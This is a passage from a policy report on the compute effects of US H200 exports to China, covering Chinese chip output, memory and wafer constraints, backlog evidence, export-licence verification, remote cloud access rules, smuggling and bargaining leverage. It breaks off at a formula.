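Other estimates use different methods. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. Huawei itself planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in 2026, according to a 2025 Bloomberg report that Gulf News carried as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The market research firm IDC also estimates shipments. Reuters obtained its estimates, and 凤凰网 relayed them in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported a 2026 target of 500,000 chips for Cambricon, a smaller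 designer.

| Company and period | Figure | Kind of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2024 | 507,000 chips | Shipments | SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder |
| Huawei, 2025 | 805,000 chips | Projected shipments | SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder |
| Huawei, 2025 | 800,000 chips | Production | Epoch AI |
| Huawei, 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Company plan, including stock | Bloomberg, in Gulf News |
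| Huawei, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Model of memory supply | Epoch AI |
| Huawei, first half of 2026 | 572,000 chips | Shipments | IDC, in 凤凰网 |
| Cambricon, 2026 | 500,000 chips | Company target | Tom's Hardware |
| Cambricon, first half of 2026 | About 100,000 chips | 5 per cent of IDC's total | IDC, in 凤凰网 |

The two forecasts for Huawei in 2026 are 1.6 million dies and, from Epoch, 1.5 million chips. The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, so 1.6 million dies make only 800,000 chips, and the forecasts differ by a factor of almost two. IDC's figure of 572,000 chips shipped by June supports Epoch's forecast. Huawei would reach 1.5 million if it shipped about 60 per cent more in the second half than in the first.

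Huawei's expected revenue, however, suggests that 1.5 million chips is too high. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Even the cheapest of the three models, the 950PR, sold for about $8,900 at the start of the year. The 1.5 million figure can be right only if Huawei gives large customers discounts or delivers many of the chips too late to count as 2026 revenue.

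Cambricon appears to be well behind its target. It would have to ship 400,000 chips in the second half of the year, four times as many as in the first.

### Memory, wafers and yield

A chipmaker needs silicon wafers as well as memory. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the country's advanced wafers. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative.

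Many of the dies on those wafers don't work. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies (the yield) shrinks exponentially with the area of the die:

yield = *e*^(−*d* × *A*)

Here *d* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the die's area. In Epoch's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 per cent, but a die of 800 square millimetres with the same defect density would yield only 12 per cent. By the same formula, the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimetres would yield 18 per cent, and the 950's dies of about 400 would yield 35 per cent. Epoch thinks this is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. Published yields are scarce and poorly sourced, but *China AI Chips*, an overview by the consultancy ChoZan, cites 20 to 40 per cent for SMIC's process.

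Huawei seems to have enough wafers even at those yields. A standard wafer holds roughly 140 of the 950's dies, enough for 14 to 28 finished two-die chips at those yields. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate would take about 3,200 to 6,400 wafers a month, or 5 to 11 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. This rough calculation leaves out losses in packaging. SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve other AI chip designers. Cambricon, which competes with Huawei for the same factories, may well be short of wafers.

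Memory is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before Washington restricted its sale in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. After that they will depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, mainly CXMT, the country's largest maker of memory chips. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch uses, estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

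Those projections may be too optimistic. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If so, Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks doubtful. Huawei ships HBM under its own name but has not said who makes it.

Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, according to a report by The Information cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Huawei probably wouldn't make its chips so hard to buy if it lacked customers. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, filling the 950DT's four memory sites would cost about $16,000.

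### Whether chipmakers have customers waiting

Prices are the best public evidence of a backlog. Three people told Reuters in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had raised their prices sharply (*Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026).

| Chip | Earlier price, yuan | Price in September 2026, yuan |
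|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Roughly 167,000 to 208,000 in July, implied by a rise of 20 to 50 per cent | More than 250,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 90,000 in January | More than 110,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 in January | More than 80,000 |

Rising prices don't prove a backlog, because memory had become more expensive and any seller would try to pass on the cost. The 950PR's price is stronger evidence of a backlog, since it rose by about a third even though the chip probably contains no HBM. But ordinary memory was also in short supply worldwide, so its cost may explain part of that increase.

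Reuters' account of Iluvatar is harder to explain by cost. The company doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips for the year and gave up chips it had meant to use itself. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand. An unnamed broker reached the same conclusion about the 950DT in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026). Huawei and the broker both have an interest in making Huawei's chips sound popular.

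According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and its share of the market, which totalled about 2 million chips, fell to 34 per cent. Huawei had 28 per cent, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7 per cent, Cambricon 5 per cent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 per cent and Hygon 3 per cent.

In the first half of 2025, Nvidia must have shipped about 1.2 million chips, around four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's sales then fell by about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese companies that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier, so other companies filled some of the gap. But Huawei would probably have taken more of Nvidia's lost sales if it had had idle capacity.

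Cambricon also reported revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, up from about 65 million a year earlier. More than 1.1 billion of that came in the first quarter, before Washington required licences for the H20 and before Beijing began to discourage purchases of it, so neither step can have started the growth.

Tom's Hardware reported Huang as saying that Nvidia's share in China had fallen to zero, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure of 34 per cent. He may have meant only Nvidia's restricted chips. IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included unlicensed Blackwell chips. Hardly any of the chips it counted can have been licensed H200s, since BIS said in mid-July that very few had been shipped.

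The evidence suggests that Chinese chipmakers had a backlog in 2026, at least for their better chips. The 30,000 to 50,000 H200s that had apparently entered the mainland by November probably displaced very few Chinese chips. They amounted to about 1 per cent of a year's purchases at the rate IDC measured. Unlimited imports could still hurt Chinese chipmakers. Sellers asked BIS for permission to export 3.4 million chips, more than twice Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output for the year, and imports on that scale could easily exceed the backlog.

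Weaker American chips may be the greater threat to Chinese sales. Epoch compares Huawei's Ascend 950PR with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell because the two have similar computing power and memory speed. Chinese companies have ordered the RTX Pro 5500, from the same Nvidia product line, by the million. The 950PR is also the Ascend chip that Huawei can most easily make in larger numbers, since it does not depend on HBM. If imports are taking orders that Huawei could have filled, those orders are most likely for chips like the 950PR.

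### Ascend chips in use

Until recently it was unclear whether Chinese chips could run a leading model for large numbers of users. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. Half got the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

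Caching explains much of that performance. The system had already processed 97.2 per cent of the input tokens and could reuse the results, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). Each card handled 26,030 new input tokens a second, or 929,600 counting the reused ones. A service whose users rarely sent the same material twice would get much less out of each card.

DeepSeek also put the revenue at 117.9 yuan per card per hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a fully loaded card that cost 250,000 yuan would bring in its purchase price in about 88 days, not counting the cost of electricity and the rest of the server. A company earning that much would want more cards even after Huawei's price increases, which again suggests that supply is what limits sales.

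Chinese chips are less proven for training. Huawei trains its own Pangu models on Ascend chips, but Epoch recounts that DeepSeek failed to train R2 on them despite help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that by July 2026 Chinese companies had more than half of the domestic market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. The broker's note on the 950DT claims that several developers have confirmed that the chip can train very large models, but it doesn't name them, and a successful training run would be better evidence.

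Specialists disagree about how mature Huawei's chip software is. Epoch considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They tested the 950PR, a chip for inference, so their view may not hold for training.

DeepSeek's work with Huawei supports Beijing's argument that American chips could slow China's own chipmaking. DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, so DeepSeek's engineers write software for Huawei's hardware. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is even influencing the design of future Ascend chips. DeepSeek would have much less reason to do this work if it could buy all the Nvidia chips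 it wanted. Imports could therefore slow Huawei's progress in software even if Huawei lost no sales this year.

### What economists have measured

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), the classic study of learning in chipmaking, used quarterly company data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. It found that each doubling of a company's cumulative output cut its costs by about 20 per cent on average, which supports the idea that orders help a chip industry develop.

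The effect of losing some orders would be fairly small, though. Suppose a chipmaker has made 1 million chips at a cost of 100 each, and making another million would cut its cost to 80. If imports displace 200,000 of those sales, its cost falls only to about 83, which is 3.5 per cent higher than it would be without the imports. Irwin and Klenow also found that little of the learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next, which weakens the case for long protection. But they studied manufacturing, and much of what Huawei needs to learn concerns software.

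Studies of American export controls have mostly measured outcomes other than China's progress in chipmaking. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), followed American suppliers after Washington restricted sales to their Chinese customers. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target, and together lost about $130 billion in market value. Controls thus seem to open more of the market to Chinese suppliers than Washington intends, but the lost market value does not show how well those suppliers meet the demand.

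*Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, 2024) used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated in each field. Greater separation was correlated with more patenting in China but lower productivity and market value among Chinese companies. This pattern is consistent with companies working hard to replace foreign technology and performing worse in the meantime.

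China's restrictions on rare earth exports are a similar case with the roles reversed. Laura Alfaro and colleagues, in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), found that after the restrictions, industries elsewhere that depended on these metals innovated more and exported more. But buyers of rare earths could respond in ways that may not be open to a developer short of AI chips, such as using less of the metal.

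None of these studies measures the effect of Beijing's import limits, and that effect would be hard to isolate in data from 2025 and 2026. The two governments changed their policies on the same products for the same buyers, often within weeks of each other, as with the H20 in August 2025. American limits on HBM were also holding down output of the Chinese chips that might have replaced the H20. 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, attributes Nvidia's decline both to American controls and to Beijing's approvals and its support for local chips.

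Slow production also makes it harder to measure how American chips affect Huawei's output. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, from wafer to finished product, compared with about three months at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Any chip that Huawei finished by June 2026 was therefore probably in production before Trump announced the H200 policy in December 2025, so output figures for the first half of 2026 can't show the policy's effect.

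### The data that would settle the question

Monthly figures on orders, deliveries and unsold stock for each Chinese chip would show whether a backlog exists and how large it is. Combined figures would not be enough, because Huawei could have a long queue for the 950DT while a smaller company struggled to sell a weaker chip. Listed designers such as Cambricon publish their inventories and customers' advance payments, which give a rough idea of any backlog, but Huawei publishes much less.

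A researcher could separate the effects of Beijing's limits from those of Washington's by comparing state-funded data centres, which Beijing has required to use Chinese chips since late 2025, with private ones, which faced the same American controls but not that requirement. If the state-funded projects bought more Chinese chips and finished on time, the requirement created sales for chipmakers with spare capacity. If they were delayed or took chips that private companies would otherwise have bought, it mostly redistributed a fixed supply.

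The most direct evidence would be the applications for H200s that companies submit to the NDRC. After refusing or reducing a request, officials could check what the company bought instead. If it bought Ascend chips that Huawei had in stock, the import would have displaced a Chinese sale, but not if the company joined Huawei's waiting list. Beijing has not published any of these applications.

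## How much computing power is at stake, and whether the conditions hold

By August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had received about 20,000 H200s. People close to the decision expected Beijing to admit fewer than 200,000, and Washington had licensed 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD. The largest of these numbers is about 44 times the smallest, so claims about how much computing power the sales give China depend heavily on which one is used.

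### Converting chips into computing power

Researchers compare chips by counting them in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the method as dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. The H200 counts as 1 because it has the same computing power as the H100, although its memory is better. AMD's MI325X counts as about 1.3. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5.

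At least 272,000 of the licensed chips are Nvidia's and at least 300,000 are AMD's, and the seller of the rest is unclear. If all the Nvidia chips are H200s and all the AMD chips are MI325Xs, the total is between 0.98 million and 1.08 million H100-equivalents.

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated its electrical capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with chips sold about four months earlier. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has roughly 1.1 million, about 14 times as many.

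Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which 430,000 will be 910Cs and the rest 950s. Assuming a 950 is equivalent to about 0.5 H100s, based on the peak speed in Huawei's published roadmap, the year's output comes to about 860,000 H100-equivalents.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Compared with Horinger | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
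| 20,000 delivered | 20,000 | 2 per cent | A quarter | 2 per cent |
| 200,000, Beijing's forecast ceiling | 200,000 | 23 per cent | 2.5 times | 18 per cent |
| 879,868 licensed | About 1 million | About 120 per cent | 12 to 13 times | About 90 per cent |

The deliveries thus equalled about a week of Huawei's production, while the licences covered more than a year of it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the imports' importance, because other Chinese designers together ship at least two-thirds as many chips as Huawei, according to IDC. The 200,000 H200s would equal between 1.4 and 5.6 Horingers, depending on where in Cottier and Bye's range Horinger falls.

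Sellers had asked to export far more, about 3.4 million chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concluded that a similar number, 3 million H200s in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That looks reasonable, since 3 million H200s equal about three and a half years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Three million is also 150 times what ByteDance and Tencent had received by August.

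### The effect on the American lead

Dan Wang's Freedom Frequency essay *America and China* puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. If China had 3 million H100-equivalents and the United States 21 million (both totals are invented), adding 200,000 H200s to China's stock would cut the ratio from 7 to about 6.6, and adding 1 million would cut it to 5.25. Supporters of the sales could easily accept the first change but would find the second harder to dismiss.

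The United States has a larger advantage over China in chip production than in existing computing capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If that ratio holds for 2026, Nvidia will make around 22 million H100-equivalents that year, and all the licensed chips would equal less than three weeks of its output.

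The gap is much wider if only chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are counted. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 200 to 1. For 2028, it estimates 11 times as much HBM and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 to 1. The estimate of 25 to 1 presumably includes Huawei's chips without HBM and those that use its foreign stockpile. Imported H200s would therefore add most in chips with fast memory, where Huawei is weakest.

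### Where raw performance misleads

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory. The H200 counts the same as the H100 although its memory is 43 per cent faster, so the measure understates the H200's value for inference. It also excludes the speed of the links between chips, which matters in training.

Poor software probably makes Chinese chips less useful than their scores suggest. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes this software as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Developers can still train on Chinese chips at extra cost. If a developer achieved 40 per cent of peak speed on an H200 but only 25 per cent on a 910C, each H200 would do the work of about 2.1 910Cs, compared with 1.3 by raw performance.

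That penalty may be shrinking. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If those were 910Cs, the cluster had the computing power of 38,000 H100s, nearly twice that of all the H200s delivered by August. But we can infer little from the parameter count about how long the training took or how often it failed.

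Location and ownership make the licensed chips even less useful. Colossus 2 belongs to one company, which can use much of it for one job, whereas the licensed chips were to be split among at least nine buyers, most of them limited to 75,000 chips from each seller. Any chips stored in a Hong Kong warehouse without electricity provide no computing power.

### What the chips could do

The table below shows what each quantity could do if its owners used all of it for one purpose. The training column assumes a 90-day run at 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed. The other columns assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second while serving many people at once, and is busy half the time. DeepSeek reported a similar speed in early 2025 for generating answers on Nvidia's H800 with a model that applies 37 billion parameters to each token.

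| Chips | Operations in 90 days of training | People served at 10,000 tokens a day | People served at 1 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 170 million | 1.7 million |
| 200,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 billion | 17 million |
| 879,868 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 billion | 76 million |

A heavy chatbot user goes through ten thousand tokens a day, while an AI agent that writes software for hours can easily use a million. The 20,000 delivered chips could therefore support a large national chatbot or a fairly small coding-agent business. This is why estimates of "users served" vary so much. The same chips would serve fewer people if the model were larger or had to read long documents before answering.

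Even the smallest quantity, 20,000 H200s, is useful for training. Training DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and these chips could repeat it almost 19 times in 90 days. The leading American developers now use far more computing power. Colossus 2 could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in the same period, more than 50 times as many as the delivered chips.

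### The Pentagon's list

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together had approval for 272,000 chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The list, which Congress required in section 1260H of the defence act for 2021, covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls and "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. A company can count as a contributor through certain links to state research programmes or industrial zones, even if it sells nothing to the armed forces.

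A listing mainly affects what the Pentagon buys. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 the ban also covers many of their products bought through third parties. A listing doesn't freeze assets or prohibit exports, so BIS could legally license H200s for Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025, if BIS accepted the assurances about military use.

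American courts have given the Pentagon considerable latitude over listings, although Xiaomi, a phone maker, won an injunction in 2021 against its listing under an earlier law. The drone maker DJI lost its challenge in 2025. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons but upheld the listing on others, including the military usefulness of DJI's technology. A listing is therefore some evidence that a company is connected with China's defence industry, but much weaker evidence that it would give the army its AI chips.

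The companies deny the connection. Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. Alibaba said it was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy. Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company baseless.

### Evidence of military use

The Chinese military has bought American AI chips. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined its public purchasing records in 2022 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. In January 2024 Reuters found tenders showing that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had acquired Nvidia chips after the 2022 controls. The quantity in each tender was small.

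These records concern older chips and mostly obscure suppliers. They don't show an approved buyer passing an H200 to the military, and no public evidence of that appears to have emerged by early December 2026. The military has stopped publishing many of its purchases, so a recent transfer probably wouldn't appear in the records.

According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026), Chinese companies and the Chinese military have obtained $10 billion of restricted chips. The figure does not separate the two, so it doesn't show how much the military received.

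The small quantities in the tenders complicate both sides' arguments. A research institute that needs a few dozen chips can probably find them whether or not Washington licenses the H200. Refusing licences therefore gives limited protection against that kind of use, and a cap of hundreds of thousands of chips gives none. Training a large model takes far more computing power, but the military might not need its own chips for that. It could use a model that a civilian company had trained on licensed H200s and published for anyone to download.

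### Checking the conditions after delivery

Before issuing a licence, BIS can read the buyer's screening procedures, look up the owners of the companies involved and compare the list of remote users with the Entity List. After delivery, it depends on the Chinese government and the buyer for verification.

Finding out whether the chips are still there is relatively easy, given access. Each chip has a serial number. If a company had moved 1 per cent of its chips elsewhere, an inspector who checked 300 at random would notice at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time:

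1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Getting access is harder, because under a 2004 arrangement China's Commerce Ministry schedules American inspections and sends its own officials along, which gives the buyer warning. In 2022 BIS adopted a policy for cases where a government blocks an inspection. After 60 days, BIS can put the company it wanted to inspect on a list that makes exports to it more difficult, and after another 60 it can begin moving the company to the Entity List. Chinese cooperation improved after that, but BIS has only around a dozen export control officers stationed abroad and has lost nearly a fifth of its staff since 2024.

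An inspector looking at a server can't tell what it is computing or for whom, because a weapons laboratory's work looks much the same from outside as a car company's. The operator's records would help, but the inspector would have to rely on the operator for them, and a customer can rent through a company with an innocent name. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without a scheme requiring providers to identify their customers.

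The January rule requires applicants for chip licenses to list the remote users they expect, but a list submitted in March is little help in identifying who logs in the following November. Chinese law may also restrict what companies can disclose. The Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether that covers a customer list requested by BIS, but a cautious Chinese cloud company would probably ask its own government first.

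The condition on model weights is the hardest to enforce, because weights are files and a copy sent to an undisclosed user leaves no trace on the chips. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act would help find missing hardware but would not track files or identify customers.

Penalties still give exporters a reason to be careful, because a civil fine can reach twice the value of a sale. They are less of a deterrent to a Chinese buyer with no business in the United States, though large companies such as Alibaba could lose future licences and access to other American technology. The conditions therefore probably work best at preventing the movement of large numbers of chips and worst at preventing quiet military use of computing time.

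### Renting chips in other countries

A developer in Beijing can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia by sending the data and instructions over the internet. For years American law mostly allowed this. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could rent out a Blackwell chip in a third country without a licence, even though BIS would refuse a licence to ship the same chip to China.

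Foreign cloud services became a much larger source of computing power for Chinese companies than licensed chip imports. In October ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese companies' remote access to these services amounted to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure is right, Chinese companies rented about 50 times as much computing power as the 20,000 delivered H200s provided, and slightly more than Huawei will produce in the year. They have this capacity only as long as they pay for it.

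Some of the users also had American approval to import chips. The New York Times reported that another company operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe in early November (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

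The line between renting and illegal supply was sometimes disputed. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of breaking export rules. He said it had acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell product, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios, according to Stan's article for The Next Web.

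#### The November rule

BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later, that narrows this route. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know the chip will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or Macau. The requirement also applies when the computing power goes to those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, or to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

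"Significant" means a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. Dividing by the performance of each chip gives the limit in hardware:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

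That is very little for training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 758 H200s more than ten years at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The limit is less strict for inference, because separate requests can run in different places. A company could in principle rent 750 H200s in each of 100 unlinked data centres, for a total of 75,000, if it could persuade BIS that the centres were unlinked.

Several other provisions make evasion harder. The requirement applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive, even if the operator took no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence, and those that miss the deadline face future export restrictions.

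The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports. Another exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommending videos. It also raises again the problem of checking how chips are used, because the same chips can recommend videos and train language models on the same day.

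Enforcement will depend partly on BIS, which seems reluctant to take responsibility for the rule. According to its press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and drafted the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) argues that American policy is more likely to settle between strict enforcement and deal-making with China than to fully adopt either.

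#### Early effects

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. That is a worst case, since Moonshot might find a licensed provider or obtain chips in China. Still, the estimate suggests that the company depended on foreign data centres for much of its training.

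Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One person said that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Chips do not explain the whole delay. The model was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

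Rental prices are less direct evidence of whether Chinese customers are leaving. Renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7 per cent less by late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. The newspaper also reported that Asian data centres were seeking American clients to replace Chinese demand. Prices would be expected to fall if Chinese customers were leaving, but new supply could also lower them.

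#### Why renting avoids Beijing's limits

Chinese import controls apply when a chip crosses the mainland border or when a company asks the state planning agency for permission to buy one. A company that rents a chip abroad does neither, so it doesn't have to clear customs or explain why a Huawei chip would not do. Until 19 November, a Chinese company needed permission from both the Chinese and American governments to import an H200, but usually needed no permission to rent one abroad. To rent any large amount of computing power, it now needs a provider with an American licence, but apparently still doesn't need import approval from Beijing.

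Renting also gave access to better hardware. A company limited to H200s at home could use B300s in Thailand, each with 2.5 times the computing power of an H200. Beijing could restrict such rentals through its controls on overseas investment or on sending important data abroad, but no report shows that it has.

### Chips that arrive without a licence

Intermediaries have also supplied restricted chips to China outside the licensing system. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders can observe little of the trade, but the middle estimate is seven times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August 2026.

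More recently, The Information has linked a former executive of Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer in Singapore, to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the full $7 billion went to Blackwell chips at an assumed $35,000 each, it bought 200,000 of them, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could be well below that, because some of the money may have paid for other server parts, and press accounts do not always separate chips that entered China from chips that Chinese companies used elsewhere.

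## Who gains bargaining power when both sides can refuse

In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called permission to export Nvidia's H20 a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in trade talks with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the same week that the administration had included the H20 in its deal over Chinese magnets. Both treated an export licence as a concession the United States could trade for something it wanted.

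Others think Beijing can make the licence worthless by refusing the import. David Sacks came close to saying this in December 2025, when he concluded that China was rejecting the H200. On the Chinese side, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. According to the paper, Beijing could see agreeing to American testing and a 25 per cent charge as recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

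A third group holds that governments should never trade security controls. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, told Chinese officials in 2023 that such matters were not open to negotiation. Representative John Moolenaar said in November 2026 that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He has, however, accepted sales of weaker chips. Part of the reasoning is that if Washington will drop a control in return for soybeans or magnets, Beijing has a reason to create new restrictions that it can offer to lift. Allies that Washington has asked to adopt the same controls may also doubt that security was ever the purpose.

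### What a permission is worth

The table shows what happens to a shipment of H200s under each combination of decisions, and what each government could then offer the other.

| | Beijing approves the import | Beijing refuses the import |
|---|---|---|
| Washington grants the licence | Chips reach the mainland. Either government can threaten to stop the next shipment. | No chips reach the mainland. Beijing can offer its approval as a concession, if Washington wants the sale. |
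| Washington refuses the licence | No chips arrive. Washington can offer a licence as a concession. | No chips arrive. Neither government can start the trade alone, so neither has much to offer. |

Washington's licence is most useful in a negotiation when Beijing would approve the import and only the American refusal stands in the way. But even then, Beijing will pay little for a licence if Chinese companies can get something nearly as good elsewhere. Albert Hirschman made the general point in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945): the power to stop a trade depends on how hard the other country would find it to replace. For one chip, the value of the licence to Beijing is roughly:

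value = *b* − *s* − *c*

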